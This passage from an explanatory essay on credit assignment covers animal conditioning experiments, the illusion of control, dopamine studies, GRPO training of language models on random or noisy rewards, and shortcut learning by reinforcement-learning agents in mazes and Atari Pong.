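$$V = p\,Q_1 + (1-p)\,Q_0.$$

The advantage of pressing is then

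$$Q_1 - V = (1-p)(Q_1 - Q_0) = (1-p)\,\Delta P.$$

If ΔP is zero, so is the advantage. The agent calculates the advantage separately for each situation, so it wouldn't credit the useless lever for pellets that came with the hum. It could still make that mistake if it couldn't hear the hum. Because of the factor $1-p$, an action the agent almost always takes has almost no advantage, even if it works very well, since the baseline already includes that action's reward.

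With a correct baseline, an agent doesn't drift toward one action under constant reward, as it would under the reward-inaction rule, but it can still drift when rewards are random. Suppose a program gets a reward half the time whatever it does, and its baseline is exactly 0.5. Each outcome is then half a point better or worse than expected, so the program still strengthens or weakens whatever it has just done. These changes average to zero across many programs, but they don't generally cancel within each one. Suppose the program uses the ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts the log-odds of pressing, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with a learning rate of 0.4. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the first trial moves the log-odds up or down by 0.1. After 100 trials, the standard deviation of the log-odds across programs is a little below 1, so a typical program presses about 70 percent or about 30 percent of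 the time, even though pressing doesn't affect the reward. Subtracting the baseline halves the variance of each change but doesn't remove it.

### Why people overestimate their control

People often think they control things that they don't. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose on each of 40 trials whether to press a button, and then showed them whether a green light came on. In one version, pressing had no effect on the light. Students who weren't depressed rated their control much higher when the light came on 75 percent of the time than when it came on 25 percent, though they had none in either case. Depressed students were more accurate, a finding that became known as depressive realism. A 2022 replication by Amelia Dev and colleagues did not find this difference between depressed and nondepressed people.

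More recent work also supports the idea that frequent outcomes make people feel more in control. In *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024) asked 281 people to look for key sequences that would produce gems. The gems appeared at random, at one of five rates between 10 and 90 percent. People's sense of control increased as the rate rose to about 50 percent, then leveled off. At higher rates they also tried fewer different sequences, so they had less chance to discover that the sequence made no difference.

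People who act more often tend to feel more in control, as Fernando Blanco, Helena Matute and Miguel Vadillo showed in two experiments in 2011. Even if an action does nothing, people may by chance see a difference in how often the outcome occurs when they act and when they don't. But how often people acted predicted their judgments of control better than the difference they had seen.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule partly explains both effects. The table shows the highest average strength a useless action reaches when the learner takes it at random on a given share of trials, with a learning rate of 0.2.

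| Probability of the outcome | Acting on 20% of trials | On 50% | On 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

When outcomes are frequent, there is more credit to divide between the action and the background while the background is still weak. When the learner acts often, the action gets more of that credit, and the background has fewer trials on which to gain strength alone. Acting often also makes the false association fade more slowly. It halves about every 37 trials if the learner acts on 80 percent of trials, and about every 18 if it acts on half.

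The rule implies that the illusion should eventually disappear, but Blanco and colleagues found that it lasted through training. People may simply be counting how often the action and the outcome occur together. If the outcome has a 75 percent chance of occurring on each trial, someone who acts on 80 of 100 trials will see the two together about 60 times, while someone who acts on 20 will see them together about 15 times. More training would add to these counts, so the illusion would not fade.

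The illusion of control fades for some people. Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, had ten people click on a colored rectangle while points arrived at random times. Participants rated their control at 4.6 out of 10 on average after the first session, and 2.3 after the second and third. By then six of the ten gave a rating of zero, but the other four still rated their control between 4 and 8. In another group, each participant first watched someone else do the task, beginning with a confederate who clicked as if clicking helped. This group rated their control higher than people who worked alone did.

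### When the wrong explanation comes first

Blocking is usually helpful, because a cue that adds no new information probably isn't the cause. But it also preserves the learner's first belief, even if that belief was wrong. Suppose a man has had a few headaches after eating chocolate, by coincidence, and now expects one whenever he eats it. He then starts drinking red wine with his chocolate, and the wine does give him headaches. Because he already expects the headaches, they don't surprise him, and he doesn't blame the wine.

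Suppose wine gives a man headaches, but he blames the chocolate he eats with it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, he will discover the mistake only if he has one without the other. If he eats chocolate without wine, he will get no headache and will blame the chocolate less. The next time he has both, the headache will be partly a surprise, and he will start to blame the wine.

Learning that the first explanation was wrong may not lead a learner to accept another. After Kamin had paired shocks with the noise and then with the noise and light together, he played the noise without shocks until the rats stopped fearing it. They still didn't fear the light, although no other cue was left to account for the earlier shocks. People can sometimes revise such judgments. In a 1985 experiment by David Shanks, people first saw two possible causes act together and then saw one produce the effect alone.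 They then gave the other cause less credit, although they had seen no new direct evidence about it.

A more noticeable cue can also reduce learning about a less noticeable one, which psychologists call overshadowing. Kamin paired a light and a quiet noise with a mild shock. The rats learned to fear the light, with a ratio of 0.03, but not the noise, with a ratio of 0.42. With a stronger shock, they learned to fear both. To explain the result with the mild shock, Kamin suggested that rats learn about the light faster, so they already expected the shock from the light before they had learned much about the noise. If the noise had been the real cause, the rats would have feared the wrong cue.

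People can make a similar error about diseases. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients with a common disease or a rare one. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but people more often diagnosed the rare one. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same result because other symptoms were better signs of the common disease and took much of the credit for predicting it, while this symptom was the best sign of the rare disease.

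Competition between cues also depends on the spacing of trials. In 2003 Steven Stout, Raymond Chang and Ralph Miller found overshadowing in rats when trials were far apart, but little when they came in quick succession. In Miller's theory, an animal judges a cue against the other things that were present with it. When trials are close together, both the stronger cue and the background become associated with the outcome, and each weakens the other's effect on the target cue. This would make it harder for a learner to rule out an irrelevant cue by comparing it with a better one.

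### Monkeys that credited neighboring choices

A learner that compares actions also has to keep track of which reward followed which action. In 2010, Mark Walton and colleagues studied this in macaques with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. The monkeys repeatedly chose among three pictures on a screen. Each picture had a different chance of producing a reward, and these chances changed during the session.

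When the best picture changed, the damaged monkeys had trouble finding the new one because they assigned credit to the wrong choices. They weren't stuck on the old choice, since they switched between pictures more than healthy monkeys did. Suppose a monkey has chosen picture A many times, then tries picture B once and gets a reward. A healthy monkey becomes more likely to choose B again. The damaged monkeys gave some of the credit to A because they had chosen it so often recently. They also let the reward from one choice influence how they valued the next one.

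These monkeys still learned from reward, but roughly as though they kept one running average of recent choices and another of recent rewards. This works well enough when a monkey makes the same choice for a long time, because the choices around a reward are then the same as the one that earned it. It fails when the monkey explores, because some of the credit for the new choice goes to the old one, so a learner of this kind can't easily correct a mistake by trying something else.

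It is less certain that the orbitofrontal cortex is responsible for this. Walton's team removed the tissue by suction, which can also cut nerve fibers that pass through it to other regions. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues later used a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares those fibers. In 2017 they reported that monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex could still learn which options were likely to bring a reward, while damage to a neighboring region, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, impaired this learning. The 2010 experiment still shows that an animal can lose the ability to credit a reward to a specific choice and still learn from rewards in general.

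### Predicting forward or searching backward

In both the Rescorla-Wagner rule and temporal-difference learning, the learner predicts what will follow a cue and then corrects the prediction. Kamin considered the possibility that a surprising shock instead makes a rat search back through its memory of the last few moments for a cause. To test this, he gave rats a second, unexpected shock five seconds after each combination of noise and light, and they learned to fear the light. But Kamin recognized that the extra shock might only have made them more alert on the next trial.

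A learner could save a lot of work by searching backward from each reward for its cause. Suppose a mouse hears 1,000 sounds in a day and gets ten drops of sugar water. Searching backward, it has to search only ten times, instead of checking a prediction after every sound. If a certain tone sounded 20 times that day and came before nine of the ten drops, the mouse can work out that sugar follows the tone 45 percent of the time.

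A learner that looks back from each reward for its cause can also mistake a coincidence for a cause. If a fan clicks every two seconds, there will be a click just before every drop of sugar. To correct for this, the learner has to take how often it finds a click when looking back from sugar and subtract how often it would find one when looking back from any other moment. The difference is zero for the fan and large for a tone that rarely comes except before sugar. This difference is also a contingency, but it compares moments with and without a reward instead of moments with and without a cue.

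In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, argued that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its causes, rather than signaling a prediction error. In one of their tests, mice received drops of sugar water at random times, and the dopamine response to each drop grew as the mice received more of them. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. This is a problem for the simplest version of the prediction-error theory, but perhaps not for every version, since the mice may also have been learning to recognize the sound or feel of the drop arriving.

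In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the forward account with an experiment. They taught mice that an odor usually led to water, then gave them extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less at the odor, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odor came before the extra water, neither the licking nor the dopamine response to the first odor changed. Water became more common without the first odor in both cases, so ΔP fell equally and can't explain the difference by itself. Jeong's model couldn't explain it either.

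The forward account can explain it in the same way that the Rescorla-Wagner rule explains blocking. Unannounced water raises what the mice expect from the background, so the odor adds less to the prediction. If a second odor announces the water, the mice associate the water with that odor, and their association between the background and water stays weak. Temporal-difference learning reproduced the results once Qian and colleagues gave the model a suitable way to represent the time between trials. That condition matters because a theory is harder to refute when researchers can choose how it represents time. Vafidis and Rangel's network also works forward, and it produces both blocking and sensitivity to contingency by learning only when outcomes are unexpected.

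Dennis Burke and colleagues, also in Namboodiri's laboratory, raised a different problem for the forward account by varying the time between rewards. Some mice had a trial with a cue and a reward about once a minute, and others about once every ten minutes. The mice with the longer wait learned roughly as much from one reward as the others did from ten, so both groups learned about the same amount per hour. Their dopamine responses to the cue developed on the same schedule.

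Psychologists have long known that animals learn in fewer trials when the trials are farther apart. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can account for some of this, because the background loses strength during a long wait without reward, but it doesn't explain why ten times the wait gives ten times the learning per trial. Burke and colleagues show that a backward search fits their data if its learning rate depends on how often rewards come. A forward learner could presumably do the same if its learning rate also rose with the time between rewards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed amount of learning per trial than against forward prediction in general.

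This scaling could make rare rewards especially misleading. If one reward after a long wait teaches as much as ten in quick succession, one coincidence after a long wait might also mislead as much as ten in quick succession. The cue in Burke's experiment did predict the reward, so the experiment didn't test whether mice learn false causes just as fast.

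## Language models rewarded once for a whole answer

A language model that is learning to solve math problems may write a thousand tokens, or word fragments, before it gets a single reward. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it doesn't show which tokens helped. A popular training method called GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, regardless of whether it helped.

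### How GRPO assigns credit

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers can then train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the code the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this approach is now the basis of most open reasoning models.

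GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four of eight answers are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If only two are correct, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

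*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that in GRPO, each token takes on the advantage of the whole answer. The update makes every token in a correct answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely. Suppose a model makes an algebra mistake, corrects it and gets the right answer. The mistake gets as much credit as the correction, and so does any mannerism, such as opening with "Great question". GRPO therefore works like an eligibility trace that doesn't fade within an answer.

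GRPO can't single out the slip within one answer, but the model can still learn to avoid it because GRPO compares many answers, and others contain the slip too. Suppose half the answers to a question contain the slip, and 30 percent of those are correct, compared with 60 percent of the rest. The slip gets credit whenever an answer containing it is correct, but it gets blame more often, and its average advantage is about −0.3.

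### An irrelevant phrase

Chance can still favor a phrase that makes no difference. Suppose a model writes eight answers, four of them contain an irrelevant phrase, and four of the eight get a reward at random. The chance that the phrase is in at least three of the rewarded answers is

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{4}{1} + \binom{4}{4}\binom{4}{0}}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{16 + 1}{70} \approx 24\%.$$

If the phrase is in exactly three rewarded answers, its advantages add up to $3 - 1 = +2$, and the update makes it more likely. If the phrase is in at most one, which is as likely as its being in at least three, the update makes it less likely. In the remaining 51 percent of cases, the credit and blame cancel.

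Over many groups, these accidents become small compared with real effects. The phrase's total advantage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 per group. If a useful step is also in half the answers, and answers are correct 75 percent of the time with it and 25 percent without it, the step gains about 2 per group. If these numbers stay the same over 100 groups, the step gains about 200, while the phrase typically gains or loses about 15. After 10,000 groups, the totals are about 20,000 and 150.

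The phrase's total is now tiny compared with the useful step's, but it has grown from 15 to 150. If the phrase is harmless, training doesn't return it to where it started. A lower learning rate reduces this drift. With a tenth of the rate, the model needs ten times as many groups to learn the useful step equally well, but the phrase drifts only about a third as far in that time. Averaging can't remove the credit given to a phrase that really is more common in correct answers, because it is rewarded consistently.

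### Training on random rewards

If rewards are completely random, every phrase and step is irrelevant to the reward, so we would expect the model to drift aimlessly. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba trained for mathematics. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and every answer had a 50 percent chance of a reward, whatever it contained.

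Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. After 300 steps of training on random rewards, its score had risen by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

In one run, each answer had a 0.1 percent chance of a reward, so only about one question per round produced any learning. The one rewarded answer to that question had an advantage of nearly 4, and the other 15 had about −0.26 each. Accuracy still eventually rose about as much as in the other random-reward runs. When no answer ever got a reward, the model didn't change, as the formula predicts.

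When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the unrewarded ones are correct too. GRPO makes the unrewarded answers less likely by the same amount, on average, as it makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shao and colleagues explain that this is why the correctness of most rewarded answers can't account for the success of random rewards.

The same training did little to improve models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo2, and made some of them worse. One difference was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers before this training, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 61 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28 percent of the time when it didn't. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95 percent.

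If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Code can't be the whole explanation, because the model improved on MATH-500 as much as before when the researchers rewarded particular wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

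The gain therefore came largely from things the model could already do. Researchers disagree about why random rewards brought them out.

### Does clipping favor likely answers?

Shao and colleagues suspect a safety feature called clipping. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, eight in their experiments, and clipping keeps the later ones from changing the model too much. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. The update tries to increase

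$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and clip keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a rewarded answer has become more than 20 percent more likely, it gets no further increase. Once a token in an unrewarded answer has become more than 20 percent less likely, it gets no further decrease.

With random rewards, the increases and decreases in a token's probability cancel on average as long as $\rho$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only the decreases count, and they push the probability back down, while below 0.8 only the increases count, and they push it back up.

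These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. Clipping can't push down a token with a probability of 0.85, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02, but it pushes the token up if its probability falls below 0.68. It pushes down a token with a probability of 0.02 once that probability passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping makes the model do more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen, that meant writing Python, which happened to help.

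To test this, they trained the model without clipping in several runs with different random seeds. These runs didn't improve on average, though some improved a lot, apparently by chance. The runs with clipping improved consistently. In other runs, they avoided clipping by making only one update per batch. Those runs stayed fairly stable, but they had an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The original paper left the exact mechanism to future work. Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation in the abstract of a February 2026 revision.

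Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. The model often improved without clipping, and clipping sometimes made it worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in their runs. They calculated from their training settings that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, and concluded that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything.

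The calculation is less convincing than the runs because comparing sizes doesn't rule out a slow effect of clipping. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a random direction each time, so it mostly cancels out. A push one-seventeenth as large that always pointed in the same direction would match the accumulated noise after about 300 updates.

Chen and colleagues agree that clipping concentrates the model on its more likely answers. In their experiments, the model's choices became more predictable with clipping and less predictable without it. But accuracy could rise in both cases, so greater predictability can't have caused every gain.

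### Had the model memorized the test?

Qwen may have seen the test questions, and perhaps their solutions, during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 percent. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On problems released after Qwen, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent.

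This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of the test. The gains from random rewards were also larger on tests that Qwen could recall more of. The table combines Wu and colleagues' measurements of memorization with Shao and colleagues' training results. AIME is a difficult American high school math competition, and the 2025 questions came out after the model.

| Test | Problems completed exactly from the first 60% | Gain from random rewards |
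|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 points |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 10.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | between −0.4 and 4.5 points |

The range for 2025 covers every kind of reward except the true reward. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but difficulty alone does not easily explain the drop from 2024 to 2025.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and performance collapsed when they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. They accept that clipping favors likely tokens, but think those tokens were mostly parts of memorized answers.

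The arithmetic experiment doesn't fully separate memory from skill. The problems involved up to ten operations and answers with many decimals, and the model's confidence in its answers was much lower than on MATH-500. A method that strengthens a model's most likely answers would fail on such problems even if memory had nothing to do with it. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which is some evidence that it learned more than a list of answers.

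*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and tries to locate the memorization inside the network, identifying particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall during this training. But its tests treat a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of the conclusion.

Some of the gain may not reflect better mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen did much worse when they put the questions in its official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement came from learning to handle the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project as Shao's paper, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat showing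 the untrained model a few worked examples.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They calculate how much random rewards cost a model compared with true ones. Suppose $n$ of $G$ answers are correct. With true rewards, the correct answers together score $n(1 - n/G)$ above the group average. With random rewards, they score zero above it on average, so the expected loss is

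$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The loss also varies less when 14 are correct, which may be why strong models trained more steadily.

But a smaller loss doesn't explain why they improved. In expectation, a model loses everything it would have learned from true rewards, whether it is strong or weak. A strong model loses less only because it had less left to learn from that question.

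The experiments are better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. With random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but training broke down at around step 150. With clipping, the model improved without breaking down. A smaller Qwen math model, which may have memorized the same test, didn't improve nearly as much. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on hard competition problems instead of easier ones, its accuracy fluctuated without much improvement.

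These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen and that memorizing the test isn't enough to produce it. Memorization may still contribute, however. Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and the model that taught it had been exposed to MATH-500, so the stronger Llama may also have learned some of the answers.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are partly compatible. If training makes a model give its most likely answers more often, accuracy will rise when those answers are mostly right, whether the model remembers them or can work them out. There is fairly good evidence that Qwen's gains depended on what it had learned in pretraining, and that memorization accounted for a large part of the gains on MATH-500. It is much less clear what pushed the model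 toward its most likely answers, because two groups that turned clipping off got conflicting results.

### When the checker makes random mistakes

Ordinary training uses rewards that are mostly right. A checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", or accept a program that fails on cases it didn't test. Let $f_+$ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate) and $f_-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects (the false-negative rate). If the mistakes are otherwise random, a correct answer earns an average reward of $1 - f_-$ and a wrong one earns $f_+$. The difference between them is

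$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

With a perfect checker, $J$ is 1. A checker that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so the learning signal shrinks to 70 percent of its full strength. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the noise stays about the same, so the model needs roughly twice as many answers to learn as reliably. If $J$ is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if $J$ is negative, training pushes the model toward wrong answers.

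GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this formula is inexact. On a question that the model gets right 10 percent of the time, the example checker's errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.38. The signal shrinks to about 56 percent of what an error-free checker would give, so the same errors do more harm on hard questions.

Several results that Gupta and Joshi collect fit the formula. In experiments on writing code, models learned when $J$ was positive, failed to learn when it was zero and got worse when it was negative. In another study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones. This lowered $J$ to 0.2, but a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with accurate rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which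 makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

Other results don't fit the formula. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30 percent of the questions, although $J$ was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. In the code experiments, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. With $J$ at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

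The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect single answers or whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every reward in up to 15 percent of groups kept the best result within 2 points of training without errors. This is probably because single errors create a signal where there should be none. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy question are correct. With accurate rewards, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the checker wrongly rejects one answer, that answer gets an advantage of nearly −4, and the model becomes less likely to use whatever wording set it apart. If the checker rejects all 16, every advantage is still zero.

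Random errors can lower the final score as well as slow learning. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Training ran for a fixed time and penalized the models for moving away from their starting behavior. With a weaker signal, such a model may stop improving earlier, because the penalty outweighs what it would gain from changing further. Training also ran without clipping, and restoring it in a brief test recovered about 6 points.

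The clearest exception is Shao's experiment with random rewards. A checker that rewards every answer with 50 percent probability has a $J$ of zero, but Qwen's score still rose by 21.4 points. The formula describes what a model can learn from its rewards, not improvements that come from the update itself or from getting used to a format. It also doesn't apply to errors that depend on a word or format the model can learn to produce, which can do much more damage than random errors. It is also hard to know how general any of these results are, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen.

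### Random rewards and free food

Shao's random rewards, like the food Skinner gave his pigeons, did not depend on what the learner did. The outcomes were similar too. Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons mostly used food-seeking behavior they already had, and Qwen used the Python it had learned in pretraining. Accidental pairings of behavior and reward don't easily explain either result, since they should have favored different behavior in different learners.

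Rewards affect pigeons and language models differently, though. Food every 15 seconds is enough to change what a pigeon does, but rewarding every answer would not change a model trained with GRPO, because each reward would equal the group's average. Random rewards change the model only because some answers get them and others don't, and the unrewarded answers count as failures. A pigeon that goes a few seconds without food isn't compared with other pigeons that were fed. Food also triggers inherited behavior in pigeons, which a reward of 1 doesn't do in a model.

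Timing also matters less for the model than for the bird. Skinner's explanation depends on what the bird was doing just before the food came, but GRPO gives the first token of an answer as much credit as the last.

The runs without clipping come closest to Skinner's idea. Shao and colleagues found that the same model sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, depending on the random seed, and they suggest that chance may have strengthened different ways of reasoning in different runs. This is what we would expect if accidents determine which habits a learner picks up. But they measured accuracy and the use of Python, so we don't know whether each run also developed its own useless habits. Someone could test this by training many copies of a model on different random rewards and comparing the phrases that became more common in each.

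## Cues that happen to accompany reward during training

Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of chance pairings, but it doesn't help when an irrelevant cue regularly accompanies reward, as when the son was in the hall each time the family's dog earned a biscuit. Some of these cues come with the training material, while others exist only because the agent has settled into a routine.

### How a routine creates correlations

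An agent that tries many actions sees events in many combinations, but once it settles on a routine, events that used to be unrelated start to occur together. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates this with an office robot that fetches coffee and photocopies. The robot learns to reach the coffee machine by a corridor and never takes the longer route through the printer room. It therefore enters the printer room only when someone has asked for copies, so it can infer the order from its location and stop keeping track of it. If the corridor is later blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with a photocopy instead.

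Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The robot's policy determines both which orders take it to the printer room and what it does there, so it creates a correlation between the room and the order. To define this exactly, let $z$ be the part of the current situation that the agent takes into account, and $z'$ the same part of the next situation. A policy $\pi$ confounds the agent's view if, for some values of $z$ and $z'$ and some action $a$, at least one of these holds:

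$$R^{\pi}(z, a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(z), a),$$

$$P^{\pi}(z' \mid z, a) \neq P^{\pi}(z' \mid \text{do}(z), a).$$

The first line concerns the reward $R$, and the second concerns the probability $P$ of what the agent encounters next. The left side of each describes the agent's ordinary behavior. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the variables in $z$ by hand and considers every situation that shares those values, including situations the policy never reaches. If the robot considers only its location, making copies in the printer room always earns a reward in ordinary behavior, but it may be wrong when someone puts the robot there with an unknown order.

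Suau and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent can look it up in a record of its recent observations. Agents trained with PPO came to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, an agent could choose the correct goal from its position alone.

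During training, Suau and colleagues also tested the agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. Scores rose in both versions at first. Once the agents had settled on their two paths, they kept doing well in the ordinary maze, but their scores in the icy version fell. They had partly learned to handle the unfamiliar path and then lost the ability.

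To check whether the agents were simply bad at recovering from a slip, the researchers switched the color in an agent's record, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch made a large difference near the end of the upper path, so the agent was still using the signal there. By 100,000 steps, the switch made no difference there, and the agent used the signal only at the start. This is good evidence that the agent had stopped using information it needed on the ice.

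Training didn't prevent this because an agent that always takes the correct path loses no reward by ignoring the signal afterward, so there is no prediction error to train it to keep using the signal. If it took the wrong path in one run out of ten, ignoring the signal would lose it up to 2 points in each of those runs, or up to about 0.2 per run on average, which would give it an incentive to remember the signal.

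Other results fit this explanation. When random actions replaced 20 percent of the agent's own, PPO kept its performance on the ice. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, also did well on the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only 10,000, recent and nearly identical runs replaced the older, more varied ones, and performance on the ice fell. But random actions didn't break the correlation in a second maze, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

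This is wrong generalization, because the agent's rule fits everything it experiences once its behavior has stabilized. Unlike the family's dog, which never heard the bell without the boy in the hall, this agent met evidence against its rule early in training but then stopped acting in ways that produced it. Similarly, an animal that avoids a harmless place never learns that the place is harmless.

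The experiments show that policy confounding can happen, but not how common it is in realistic tasks, because Suau and colleagues built the mazes to demonstrate it. They also cite signs of it in video games. Some Atari games always start the same way, and agents have scored well in them by memorizing a sequence of actions. Other agents seem to have used a game's timer or background clouds to choose actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025) notes that researchers have studied similar errors in programs that learn by imitation, but those programs copy someone else's behavior and don't help create the correlation.

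### Pong agents that watch the opponent

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The built-in opponent moves its paddle toward the ball's height, so the two are usually level. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of play against a random player. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle, and *HackAtari* (2024) describes agents that learned to follow the paddle instead of the ball.

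Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision, showed that Pong agents responded to the ball and both paddles, as a good player would. Researchers could easily have missed that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, point out that such maps don't show how an agent uses what it sees, and argue that only a change to the game can expose the shortcut. In one of their versions, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. This makes the game no harder, but the agent can no longer infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. They report that agents play worse when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves.

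They made similar changes to other Atari games, mostly simplifications, and compared agents with about 130 people. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a changed version. On average, people did better on the changed version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the standard learning algorithm that handled the changes best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. The agents had trained on 200 million frames per game, which is over 900 hours of play at 60 frames per second, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference.

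People may do better because they already know what a ball is. A program that has only played Pong has no prior knowledge that favors the ball over a paddle that moves with it. The paddle is also larger on the screen, so the program may learn about it sooner, much as Kamin's rats learned about a light and then learned little about a quiet noise.

In the newest tests, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Their changes to Pong include a lazy opponent and one that moves at random. They trained agents on the original versions of 15 games and tested them on modified versions without further training. The agents generally did worse and rarely did better. The average result covers changes of color and rules as well as broken correlations, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss came from shortcuts like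 the one in Pong.

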